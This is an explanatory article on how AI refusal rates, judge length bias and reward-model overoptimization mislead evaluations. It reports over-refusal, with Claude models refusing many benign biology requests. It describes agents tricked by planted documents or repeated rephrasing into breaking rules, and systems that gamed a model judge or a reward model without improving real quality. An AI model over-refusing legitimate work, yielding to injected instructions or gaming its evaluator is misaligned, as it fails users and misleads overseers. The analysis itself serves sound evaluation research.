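The over-refusals varied by task. Anthropic's four Claude models refused 10.1% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure but 83.6% of benign requests to design an enzyme. Weidener and colleagues think Anthropic's safeguards respond to how directly someone could use the output, although they did not rule out a simpler keyword filter.

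### Where the ranking turns over

Weidener and colleagues do not report a correlation between overall refusal and J, but their table is enough to calculate one. Over all 19 models the rank correlation is about +0.78, so a higher refusal rate generally goes with a higher J. Among the seven models that refuse most, the correlation is about -0.77, while among the other twelve it is +0.94. Twenty pairs of those top seven models have different refusal rates, and the model that refuses more has the higher J in only three of them, a pairwise accuracy of 15%.

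The sign changes because of how the two quantities combine the same rates. If we leave the borderline prompts aside, the overall rate is half the sum of dual-use refusal d and benign refusal b, while J is their difference. The covariance of a sum and a difference is simple:

cov(d + b, d - b) = var(d) - var(b).

A higher refusal rate goes with a higher J as long as models differ more in d than in b. Over all 19 models, the standard deviations are 43 percentage points for d and 28 for b. Among the seven strict models, they are 7 points for d and 28 for b, so differences in overall refusal mostly reflect how many harmless requests these models refuse. Refusal rate can therefore separate models with almost no safeguards from those with some, but it ranks the strict models in roughly the reverse of their order by J.

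Seven models are a small sample. A rank correlation among seven must reach about 0.79 in size to pass the usual significance test, and -0.77 falls just short. Four of the seven also come from one company, and three of those four behave almost identically.

The seven models would have tied on a test that used only the control prompts, rather than ranking in reverse order, because all seven refused all 75 times. This saturation would have hidden the difference between a model that refuses 3% of benign requests and one that refuses 91.5%.

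One model in the study, DeepSeek R1, has a negative J (-0.004). Weidener and colleagues classify anything below zero as systematic inversion, but this score reflects one refusal in 235 replies to benign prompts and none in 235 replies to dual-use prompts, which is too little evidence to call the model's refusals inverted.

### From Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7

The clearest reversal in the study is between versions of one model on the same prompts. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 performed almost identically. With Opus 4.7, overall refusal rose from 75.0% to 90.9%, while J fell from 0.671 in Opus 4.5 to 0.234. Anyone comparing the versions by refusal rate would have picked Opus 4.7 as the safest.

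J could only fall, because Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt. Additional refusals had to come from the other two levels, and most came from the benign one, where the refusal rate rose from 32.9% to 76.6%. If a prompt counts as refused when most of its five replies are refusals, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, 21 of them benign, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. The five replies to a prompt are not independent, but 21 changes among 47 benign prompts, all in the same direction, are very unlikely to be due to chance.

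Both numbers moved back in the next version. Applied Scientific Intelligence, the authors' company, maintains the *RefusalBench* leaderboard, which lists an overall refusal rate of 83% and a J of 0.43 for Claude Opus 4.8. Two of the three models that classify replies had changed by then, so the comparison is less exact. Still, overall refusal and J have moved in opposite directions in both of the last two releases.

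### Should a model refuse the dual-use prompts?

All of this assumes that refusing a dual-use prompt is right. But these prompts keep a legitimate research context, and a protein that binds to a toxin might become an antidote or a detector. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a refusal at this level was justified. Experts would have to judge each request to provide the reference labels that the benchmark lacks.

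The paper also reports a second version of J, which counts the control prompts as harmful and still counts the benign prompts as harmless. Grok 4.20 stays first, with 0.970. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from eighth place to second, with 0.922, because it answers most dual-use prompts and refuses nearly all the control prompts. GPT-5.4 Mini falls from fifth to sixteenth, with 0.064. Over all 19 models, the rank correlation between overall refusal and J drops to about +0.36, too small to distinguish from zero. Among the seven strict models, it remains -0.77. The paper mainly uses the first version of J and the leaderboard uses the second, so they can show quite different values for the same model.

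GPT-5.4 Mini refused 42.1% of the dual-use prompts but only 10.7% of the control prompts, even though the control prompts are plainly more harmful. Part of the gap may come from how refusals were measured. About a third of the model's dual-use refusals were indirect. A program checked the control replies by looking for refusal phrases in the first 600 characters, and it could easily miss indirect refusals.

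A third view is that the dual-use prompts are legitimate research and a model should answer them. The natural score is then the refusal rate on control prompts minus the refusal rate on dual-use prompts. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super would lead with 89.3 - 6.8 = 82.5 points, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 79.0. Grok 4.20 would drop to 18.3, and all four Claude models would score zero. Which of these rankings is right depends on what a model ought to refuse, which can't be determined by counting refusals.

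### Weighting the two errors by their cost

J also treats a percentage point of missed harm and a percentage point of over-refusal as equally bad, so models that behave differently can get similar scores. In *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?*, DeepSeek V3 refused 78% of harmful prompts and 23% of harmless ones. R1-Distill, a smaller model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, refused 65% and 8%. Their J values are 0.55 and 0.57, even though V3 is more cautious and less helpful than R1-Distill.

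A cost-weighted version is easy to derive. Let π be the share of requests that are harmful, C the cost of answering a harmful request, and c the cost of refusing a harmless one. The average cost per request is

π C (1 - h) + (1 - π) c o.

The model with the lowest cost is the one with the highest value of

k h - o, where k = π C / ((1 - π) c).

J is the special case where k is 1. If one request in a thousand is harmful, and answering it does 5,000 times as much damage as refusing a harmless request, k is about 5. If harmful requests are rarer or less dangerous, k may be well below 1.

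If the dual-use prompts are counted as the harmful ones, Grok 4.20 keeps its lead only while k, the weight of missed harm relative to over-refusal, is below 1.6. Above that, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores higher, because its 18.3 extra points of dual-use refusal outweigh its 29.3 extra points of benign refusal. Above 4.0, Claude Opus 4.7 also overtakes Grok. The reversal among the seven strict models weakens as k rises. The rank correlation between overall refusal and the weighted score goes from -0.77 at k = 1 to -0.31 at k = 3, and to about zero at k = 5. Anyone who thinks that the dual-use prompts are harmful, and that missed harm is several times as important as over-refusal, therefore has little reason to call refusal rate a reversed measure of safety in this group.

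The comparison between Opus 4.5 and 4.7 is much more robust. Both refuse every dual-use prompt, but Opus 4.7 over-refuses more, so it is worse at any k. The scoring most favorable to Opus 4.7 counts the borderline prompts as harmful too. It refuses 96.2% of those, compared with 91.9% for Opus 4.5. Its average h is then about 2 points higher, but its over-refusal is 44 points higher, so it would score better only if k were above 20.

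The weights also don't affect the correlation if harm is measured with the control prompts. All seven strict models refuse every control prompt, so they differ only in over-refusal, and the correlation stays at -0.77. The case for a reversal is therefore strongest for people who want models to refuse blatant requests and help otherwise.

### Filters, partial answers and the authors' interest

A refusal may not come from the model. Companies can run separate filters that block a request before it reaches the model or block the reply afterwards, and RefusalBench counts a blocked reply as a refusal. Every Anthropic refusal of a control prompt was a block of this kind. On the main prompts, 2,218 of 2,223 refusals by Claude models carried the same reason code, which refers to safety policy.

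Weidener and colleagues also varied the system prompt for five models on 36 of the prompts. Opus 4.7's refusal rate stayed between 94.4% and 100% under four different system prompts, while Amazon's Nova Pro went from 0% under three of them to 86.7% under the fourth, which told it to refuse when in doubt. The contrast suggests that a filter outside the model produces most of the Claude refusals. The source of a refusal need not matter to a biologist choosing a service, but it matters to someone studying how training affects a model, because the change in Opus 4.7 could be a stricter filter around a model that behaves much as before. The Nova Pro result also suggests that ranking models by refusal rate under a single system prompt can be misleading.

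The count of refusals also misses answers that are only partly helpful. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17.0% of the dual-use prompts but gave partial, hedged answers to another 64.3%. Such an answer might be a complete procedure with a disclaimer or a harmless change of subject, and Weidener and colleagues have not yet examined which. An alternative is to judge the content of each reply, as *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did with Chinese prompts. Four models gave unsafe replies to 0.93% to 3.35% of plainly worded queries, but to 11.68% to 30.05% of queries that disguised the harmful request. RefusalBench did not test disguised requests. A model might also recognise the benchmark's blunt control prompts as a test and refuse them more readily than similar requests in real use.

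RefusalBench was also written by people with a stake in its results. All five work for Applied Scientific Intelligence and report that models have refused routine tasks in practice, so they would probably benefit if models refused less. They fixed the main prompts before testing any model and published the results with their classifications, which limits how far this interest could have influenced the numbers. It could still have affected which requests they called legitimate.

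### Two other audits from 2026

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (-0.032) between how often a model refused benign prompts and how often it produced unsafe content in response to toxic ones. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.70% of benign prompts and gave unsafe replies to 11.70% of toxic ones, while the rates for Qwen-2.5-7B were 0.80% and 0.16%.

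Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate gives essentially no information about its vulnerability to harmful requests. Their result supports this only for refusals of benign prompts, because they did not correlate safety with refusals of toxic ones. It also looks inconsistent with the 0.878 correlation from OR-Bench, which implies that models that over-refuse more also refuse more harmful requests. Besides the different models, one likely reason is that a model can respond to a toxic prompt without refusing or writing anything harmful. Al Hasan and Biswas count such a reply as safe, but in a refusal rate it counts as a failure to refuse.

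An agent, a model that carries out tasks over many steps with software tools, may refuse a request and later comply with it. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on simulated office and business tasks in which a user or a planted document tried to get them to break a rule. If an agent refused, the simulated user could rephrase the request or claim to have permission. GPT-4o refused at first in 57% of these attempts, but it later complied in about a quarter of the cases it had refused. Mistral Large 3 later complied in 60% of the cases it had at first refused, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 5%. A test that stops at the first refusal would make agents that often give way look safer than they are.

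Refusal frequency ranks agents by safety almost perfectly in Asif and colleagues' data, although they say it is not enough to do so. The rank correlation between first refusals and unsafe outcomes is -0.99. The covariance condition explains why there is no reversal. Agents that refused more harmful requests generally refused fewer legitimate ones, so r is negative and refusing more harmful requests goes with a higher J. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best rates on both counts and Mistral Large 3 the worst, perhaps because these agents differ mainly in ability rather than caution. The exact figures need care because, for four models, the reported share of attempts that began with a refusal and ended in an unsafe action is larger than the reported share of all attempts that ended in one, which is impossible if both describe the same runs.

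## Response length in preference and safety scores

Length also affects scores meant to measure other things. Developers often compare language models by asking a person or another model which of two answers is better, and these judges tend to choose the longer one. In safety tests, short answers can score better, because most refusals are only a sentence or two, so a model that writes little may look safe.

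*Play Favorites* (2025) found that model judges' scores rise with response length, both overall and on each quality the judges rated. A longer answer may deserve a higher score because it contains more useful content, but not if the extra words add nothing. Suppose someone asks how to reset a router. One answer gives the right steps in 50 words and deserves 8 points out of 10. Another takes 350 words, gets a step wrong and deserves 6. If the judge adds a point for every 100 words, the short answer scores 8.5 and the long one 9.5. The worse answer scores higher because its 300 additional words add three points, more than the two-point difference in quality.

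A preference for length can reverse the ranking of a whole set of models only if better models tend to write shorter answers. This follows from the covariance condition in the surgeon example.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each one, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily verbosity changes the win rate. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition, but it scored 22.9% when told to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

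To correct for this, they fitted a regression that predicts the judge's choice:

P(model beats baseline) = logistic(θ + φ tanh(d) + ψγ).

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The constant θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline. The difference in length between the two answers, divided by its standard deviation, is d, and φ is the effect of length on the judge. The function tanh levels off, so that once an answer is much longer than the baseline's, more words make little difference. The last term allows for instructions on which the baseline is unusually strong or weak. The calculation has four steps:

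1. Estimate γ, the difficulty of each instruction for the baseline, from all the models on the leaderboard together.
2. Fit θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, so that adding a new model leaves the old scores unchanged.
3. Set the length term to zero, as if both answers were equally long, and calculate the probability of winning on each instruction.
4. Average these probabilities over the 805 instructions.

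If a model has θ = -0.4 and φ = 0.8, and its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, its length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. If we ignore the instruction term, its predicted win rate is logistic(-0.4 + 0.61), or 55%. Removing the length term lowers this to logistic(-0.4), or 40%, so the model is predicted to lose to the baseline.

The adjustment also changed the order of real models. Snorkel's model, built on one of Mistral's, wrote answers nearly twice as long as GPT-4's and had a higher raw win rate, 34.9% compared with 23.6%. After adjustment, GPT-4 had the higher win rate, 38.1% compared with 30.0%.

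Dubois and colleagues used Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, as their reference. Across 38 models, the win rate's rank correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 after they corrected for length. The p-value for that gain is 0.07, so it could be due to chance. The raw win rate clearly did not rank these models in reverse order, although length may have put particular pairs in the wrong order.

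Asking for detail also raised the adjusted score less than the unadjusted one. For the baseline model, the gap between the concise and detailed prompts shrank from 41 percentage points to 10. It shrank much less for two weaker models, from 13.8 to 12.2 points for an older version of GPT-4 and from 15.2 to 12.1 for Claude 2.1. Either the regression misses part of the judge's bias, or these models give better answers when they write more.

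### Agreement with people since 2024

The gain in agreement did not reappear in a later comparison. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, compared several benchmarks with Arena's April 2025 rankings of 23 models. AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena was 0.761 with the raw win rate and 0.746 with the length-controlled win rate. These Arena rankings were also adjusted for style, including length, which should have favoured the length-controlled win rate. On Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark with harder questions, adjusting for style lowered the correlation from 0.905 to 0.882.

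Adjusting for length can fail to correct a ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked 18th in Arena and Qwen2-72B ranked 73rd, but Qwen2-72B had the higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval, 43.0% to 32.0%. With length control, Qwen2-72B still led, 48.7% to 46.5%.

All the benchmarks agreed with Arena less than their designers had reported. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the newer, stronger models are harder to tell apart. Their table fits this explanation. Among the ten models Arena ranks highest, the correlation works out to about 0.30 for the raw win rate and 0.16 for the controlled one, and with so few models neither can be distinguished from zero.

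Length control did better in combination with IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model follows explicit instructions. Averaging the two benchmarks' rankings gave a correlation with Arena of 0.925 using the controlled win rate and 0.891 using the raw one. But IFEval alone reached 0.919, so adding the controlled win rate barely improved the correlation and adding the raw one lowered it.

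Researchers still use length control. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) reports length-controlled win rates that differ from the raw ones by only one or two points. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), three judges preferred the answers of Qwen3-Next-80B to those of the larger Qwen3-235B. The smaller model writes longer answers, but it also won under two kinds of length control.

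A claim that one model is better "after controlling for length" can depend on how the researchers controlled for it. In another comparison from the same paper, with Claude Haiku as the judge, a model called Flash-Lite beat one called Flash on the subset of answers similar in length, but Flash won under the regression.

Judges' accuracy can also vary with answer length. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorted the answers in six datasets into quarters by length and tested four model judges on each quarter. On three datasets, the judges generally became less accurate as answers grew longer. On another, they were most accurate around the second quarter, and on the remaining two, their accuracy did not decline consistently. Dubois and colleagues tested their correction only on AlpacaEval's fairly simple English instructions, so it may not work for long reports.

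### Short refusals and safety

Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, studied the link between length and refusal in 12 models. They wrote 600 requests that vary separately in how alarming the wording is and how much harm an answer could do. Refusals were typically half as long as normal answers. Llama models' refusals were 5% to 6% as long, while reasoning models' refusals were closer in length to their normal answers.

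With a difference as large as Llama's, average length mostly reflects the refusal rate. If answers average 400 words and refusals 20, a model that refuses 30% of requests averages 286 words and one that refuses 60% averages 172. Neither the refusal rate nor the average length shows whether the extra refusals were justified. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused about 65% of harmless requests phrased in alarming language, so a short reply from that model is weak evidence that it avoided any harm.

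Wu and colleagues found that refusing makes responses shorter. They call output length an "implicit safety control", but they did not show that making a response shorter makes it safer. They also found that refusals of harmful requests were much shorter when the request's wording was alarming than when it was neutral. The length of a refusal therefore depends partly on how a request sounds, even when the potential harm is similar.

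Comparing refusals only with other refusals removes the difference between refusing and answering. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) made this comparison using versions of Llama-3-8B that they had trained to refuse in different ways. A model judge rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 (safest) to 5. The table covers the 998 responses that a separate check classified as refusals.

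| Training material | Refusals | Average words | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal phrases | 315 | 16.95 | 1.09 |
| An existing chat model's replies | 331 | 25.68 | 1.05 |
| Explanations of why the request is harmful | 352 | 70.53 | 1.09 |

Across all 998 refusals, the correlation between length and harmfulness was 0.208. Longer refusals were slightly more harmful, but length accounted for only about 4% of the variation. This result also depends on only about 37 refusals, because the other 96.3% all got the safest score. The correlation must come mostly from differences within the three groups, since refusals in the group with the longest ones were no more harmful on average than those in the group with the shortest.

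The researchers capped every response at 100 tokens, which probably cut off many of the explanatory refusals. The data therefore provide little evidence about long refusals, in which a model might go on to reveal something harmful.

Zhang and colleagues also changed length directly. They paired each harmful prompt with a terse refusal and with a padded one that added words but no content, and the judge gave both the safest score. This is good evidence that the judge does not rate responses as more harmful for being longer, but weaker evidence that padding cannot improve a score, because the terse refusals already had the best possible score. Testing that would require padding responses that start with a middling score.

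### When adjustment creates the reversal

Whether to adjust for length depends on why longer answers score higher. Suppose two models each answer two questions about combining medicines, and each answer gets a score out of 10.

| Model | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 6.5 |
| A | 250 | 9.5 |
| B | 50 | 4.5 |
| B | 150 | 7.5 |

Model A averages 8 points with 200-word responses, and model B averages 6 points with 100-word responses. Within each model, every additional 100 words is associated with three more points. A regression with terms for model and length compares the two at equal length. At 150 words, the predicted scores are 6.5 for A and 7.5 for B, so A's two-point lead becomes a one-point lead for B.

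If the judge awards three points per 100 words regardless of content, B is better even though its raw score is lower, and the adjustment corrects the ranking.

Now suppose the scores come from a pharmacist who accurately rates how well each answer protects the patient, and longer answers score higher because they contain fuller warnings. Model A's patients are then safer, and adjusting for length creates a reversal by ranking Model B higher. Length is a mediator here, because A is safer partly because it writes enough to explain the dangers. Model B might be safer than A if it wrote as much, but patients receive the shorter answers it actually writes.

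The lengths and scores are identical in both cases, so no regression on them can show which case applies. Distinguishing the cases requires a reference label or an experiment that changes length but not content, as with the padded refusals.

Length can also be a confounder, because longer answers may contain both more links and more useful advice. A test of whether links themselves indicate usefulness should therefore compare answers of equal length.

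Dubois and colleagues treat length as an "undesirable mediator". In their diagram, the choice of model affects length, which affects the judge. Their regression estimates the model's effect with that path removed. They acknowledge that this assumes one wants to compare the models as if their answers were equally long.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* gives a reason to doubt that all of length's effect on win rate is undesirable. It divides win rate into desirability, which covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, and information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which does depend on length. In its experiments, length affected judges through information mass. If some of that information is useful to the reader, setting the length term to zero removes credit for some real quality.

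Dubois and colleagues attacked their own method and found that adjusting for length can fail badly. They cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7% because most of the answers were too short to be any good. The regression attributed these losses to length and so discounted them, predicting a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. A penalty that keeps φ small reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

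It is often harder to tell whether extra length is useful. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences that scored poorly on length-controlled AlpacaEval. The paper suggests that the length correction penalised the model for writing answers about 200 characters longer than a comparison model's. The length difference alone doesn't show whether the extra text was padding, in which case the low score was right, or answered the question more fully, in which case the score was too low.

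With reference labels, researchers can measure a judge's length bias more directly. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines this bias as the judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better minus its accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is better. A judge that is right on 80% of the first kind of pair and 50% of the second has a bias of 30 percentage points towards length. A judge that always picks the better answer has no bias on this measure, even if its choices correlate strongly with length.

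The same paper shows why a judge's overall accuracy can hide the problem. Its judges tended to favour the answer that seemed more informative, which is usually the longer one. They were right more than 65% of the time when that preference was misleading in 32% of pairs, but only slightly more often than chance when it was misleading in half.

### A prompt that makes answers longer

In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) adjusted several measures for length in one experiment, with very different results across the measures. They asked four models to reason about 100 everyday ethical dilemmas under two prompts. The first was an instruction to think step by step. The second was an instruction to name a protagonist, list the people affected, project the consequences and state what was uncertain before deciding. This narrative prompt made answers several times as long in three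 models and 1.55 times as long in Grok 4.1 Fast.

Cooper and Velásquez tested whether the narrative prompt changed the complexity of the reasoning, using seven measures of the text, such as how far a compression program could shrink it. For GPT-5.4 Nano, the correlation between the prompt and the compression ratio was -0.87, but it shrank to -0.02 after they removed the part that length predicts. In the three models whose answers grew most, the same adjustment reduced every correlation above 0.7 in absolute value to below 0.21. Grok still had a moderate correlation of -0.44 for the compression ratio, but they say it is in the opposite direction from their prediction. They treat the claim as falsified.

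Adjusting for length was appropriate here because a compression program finds more repetition in a longer text and shrinks it by a larger proportion. Length therefore changes the measure even if the reasoning is equally complex.

The number of affected people an answer names is a different case, because naming more people takes more words. Cooper and Velásquez compare the prompts using Cliff's delta, the share of pairs in which the narrative answer has the higher count minus the share in which it has the lower one. For Claude Haiku 4.5, delta was 0.93 before adjustment for length and 0.07 after. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 0.91 before and -0.04 after. Taken alone, the adjusted figures suggest that the narrative prompt only made answers longer.

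A second experiment casts doubt on that reading. The researchers wrote another step-by-step prompt that asked for detail and several perspectives, and based its token limit on the length of each model's narrative answers. The narrative answers still named more people than these detailed ones, with a delta of 0.79 for Haiku and 0.88 for Sonnet. In the first experiment, nearly all the long answers came from the narrative prompt, so the regression could hardly separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of length. The second experiment is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because a shared limit does not guarantee equally long answers. Grok's detailed answers were longer than its narrative ones, and its delta was only 0.14.

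Adjustment even produced large effects where there had been almost none. For the study's count of frameworks, presumably ethical theories, GPT-5.4 Nano's delta was 0.01 before adjustment and -0.92 after. The adjusted deltas for the other three models were between -0.80 and -0.89.

Ties probably explain this. Suppose two answers of 100 and 600 words each mention one framework, and the regression predicts an increase of 0.01 frameworks per unit of log length. Subtracting the predicted part puts the longer answer 0.018 below the shorter one. Cliff's delta ignores the size of a difference, so it now counts the tie as a full win for the shorter answer. If most pairs are tied, this alone can push the delta close to -1, and the narrative prompt appears to remove frameworks from the answers even though the actual counts hardly changed.

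## Optimising a metric past the point where it agrees with its target

A judge that favours long answers does limited harm if people use it only to compare finished models. It does more harm when a developer trains a model to raise the judge's score, because each round of training can make the answers longer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions trained models that wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

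In his 1975 work on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody relies on it to control something. The better-known version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

### Four variants of the law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four variants of Goodhart's law in 2018. A company might judge its delivery drivers by how many parcels they deliver in a day, as a proxy for how well they serve customers.

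- Regressional: the driver with the highest count is probably good but probably also had an easy route, so the service is less outstanding than the count.
- Extremal: among ordinary drivers, those with higher counts are more competent, but the only way to reach an extreme count is to throw parcels over gates.
- Causal: experienced drivers deliver more parcels and also know their customers. The company raises the counts by splitting orders into smaller parcels, and service stays the same.
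- Adversarial: a driver who wants the bonus marks parcels as delivered and dumps them.

The regressional variant usually weakens a metric without reversing it. Suppose the proxy is the target plus unrelated noise with an average of zero, and both follow a bell curve. Then

expected target = average + (proxy score - average) × var(target) / (var(target) + var(noise)).

If the target and the noise have equal variance, each extra point on the proxy corresponds, on average, to half a point more of the target. This fraction is never negative, so a higher score is still better, although some other kinds of noise give worse results.

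The causal variant also leaves the target unchanged, unless the change that raises the proxy itself harms the target, as in the surrogate paradox. The extremal and adversarial variants can directly make a metric move opposite to its target, because the highest-scoring options may be ones that nobody had seen when the proxy looked sound, or ones that somebody designed to deceive.

### Choosing the best of n answers

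A reward model is trained to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Developers use its score to train other models, or to pick the best of several answers. Measuring how real quality changes as the score rises would take a very large number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, which they called the "gold" model, in place of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of the labels. They then optimised against a small model and tracked the gold model's score.

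In the simpler of their two methods, a language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. The amount of optimisation depends on how far this selection shifts the distribution of answers away from the starting model's. The usual measure of the shift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for the best of n answers is log n - (n - 1)/n, with natural logarithms. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score R, measured from its starting value, follows

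R = d(a - bd),

where a and b depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. The table uses a = 1 and b = 0.25, which are illustrative values, and assumes that the proxy score equals d. In the experiments the proxy score also grew roughly in proportion to d at high values, though the researchers could not fit it precisely.

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gold score | Proxy score |
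|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 1.18 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 3.16 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |

Picking the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 already achieves 83% of the possible gain. Picking from 60,000 gives a worse answer than picking from 10, but still a better one than picking at random. The proxy therefore wrongly ranks n = 60,000 above n = 150, though it correctly ranks both above n = 1.

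Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, where it still held. This is better evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The last row of the table is far outside the range they tested.

The second method was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself to raise its score. The formula becomes R = d(a - b log d), with different values of a and b. The gold score returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, rather than twice that distance. Reinforcement learning also needs much more divergence than best-of-n selection for the same effect, so d cannot be used to compare the two methods.

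Larger reward models gave higher peaks and slower declines. More preference data had the same effect, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the extremal variant, since ordinary noise cannot cause it. As optimisation continues, the answers become less like those the reward model learned from. The researchers didn't expect the adversarial variant, because their models were too weak to manipulate the score deliberately. The experiment does not capture any difference between the gold model's scores and what people actually want.

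### What later work confirmed and revised

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train a language model directly on preference data, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits their results when quality is measured by win rates judged by GPT-4. A penalty on length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate, but did not stop the decline and may have made it worse. Training can evidently still exploit other biases after one known bias is removed.

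Lecture slides by Lambert describe the same pattern in practical training runs, where the reward keeps rising while other evaluations peak and then decline. The slides summarise experience rather than a controlled experiment.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

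√(the smaller of log M and K).

While K is smaller than log M, this matches the early rise in the older formula, since √K is d. Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation cannot help, because the data contain no more information about which answers are good. Collecting ten times as many comparisons therefore raises the useful limit on divergence by only about 2.3 units. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by about 40%.

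The researchers tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, selecting from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M without the root explained 99.0%, a difference too small to show which form is right. With accurate labels, the root did fit better for the larger reward models. All the labels came from a model, and the researchers have not tested the rule with human preferences.

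The theory behind the rule concerns the best achievable gain, which levels off but does not fall. In the proof, the reward model's score for each answer is exactly the average gold score implied by the data. Such a model may have limited information, but choosing answers by its score never lowers the expected result. A shortage of data alone would therefore only produce a plateau. The decline comes from reward models that are confident about answers for which they have little evidence.

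*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites work by Khalaf and colleagues on selection among answers, in which true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly.

### Rare, very large errors

Whether noise can reverse a metric depends on how often it produces extreme values. Suppose 10,000 applicants take a test that measures their ability exactly, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. A clerk then mistakenly adds 1,000 points to 10 random scores. If an employer picks the top 1,000 applicants, their average ability is about 95, as it is for the top 100. The top 20 average only 75, because half of them are there by mistake. The top 10 are all there by mistake and average 50, the same as applicants picked at random.

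In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out this dependence for a metric that equals the goal plus an unrelated error. They call Goodhart's law weak if further optimisation becomes useless for the goal, and strong if it becomes harmful. In a power-law distribution, very large values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve.

| Goal | Error | Goal as selection becomes stricter |
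|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | Keeps rising |
| Evenly spread between limits | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Evenly spread between limits | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average |
| Power law | Power law with rarer extremes | Keeps rising |
| Power law | Power law with more frequent extremes | Rises, then falls |

The reversal in the third row happens because the errors follow a power law. With such errors, the larger the error an option needs to pass the cut-off, the further it tends to overshoot. Poor options need the largest errors, so among the options that pass, the poor ones tend to have the highest scores.

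Wahi reports a case that fits the weak form. An automatic procedure rewrote the instructions for a system that identifies defects and explains them, and the share of explanations that a model judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had only adopted vocabulary that made the judge more likely to pass an explanation, and its precision in identifying defects did not change.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough limit for safe selection. If the metric and the goal have a correlation of ρ, selecting a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² - 1) can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is the top 48%. Picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits are much too strict as a general rule. In one of their examples, where both the goal and the error follow power laws, the formula gives a limit of one option in 256, but harm begins only at around one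 in four million.

If the error is unrelated to the goal, a better option is always at least as likely as a worse one to pass a given cut-off. Even when the reversal is strong, selection therefore cannot do worse on average than choosing at random. Strict selection can still lose all the gains from moderate selection, as with the top 10 applicants.

Stricter selection can make the expected goal worse without limit when the size of the most extreme errors depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where this happens because the worst options have the most extreme errors, even though the errors average zero and have the same small variance at every level of the goal.

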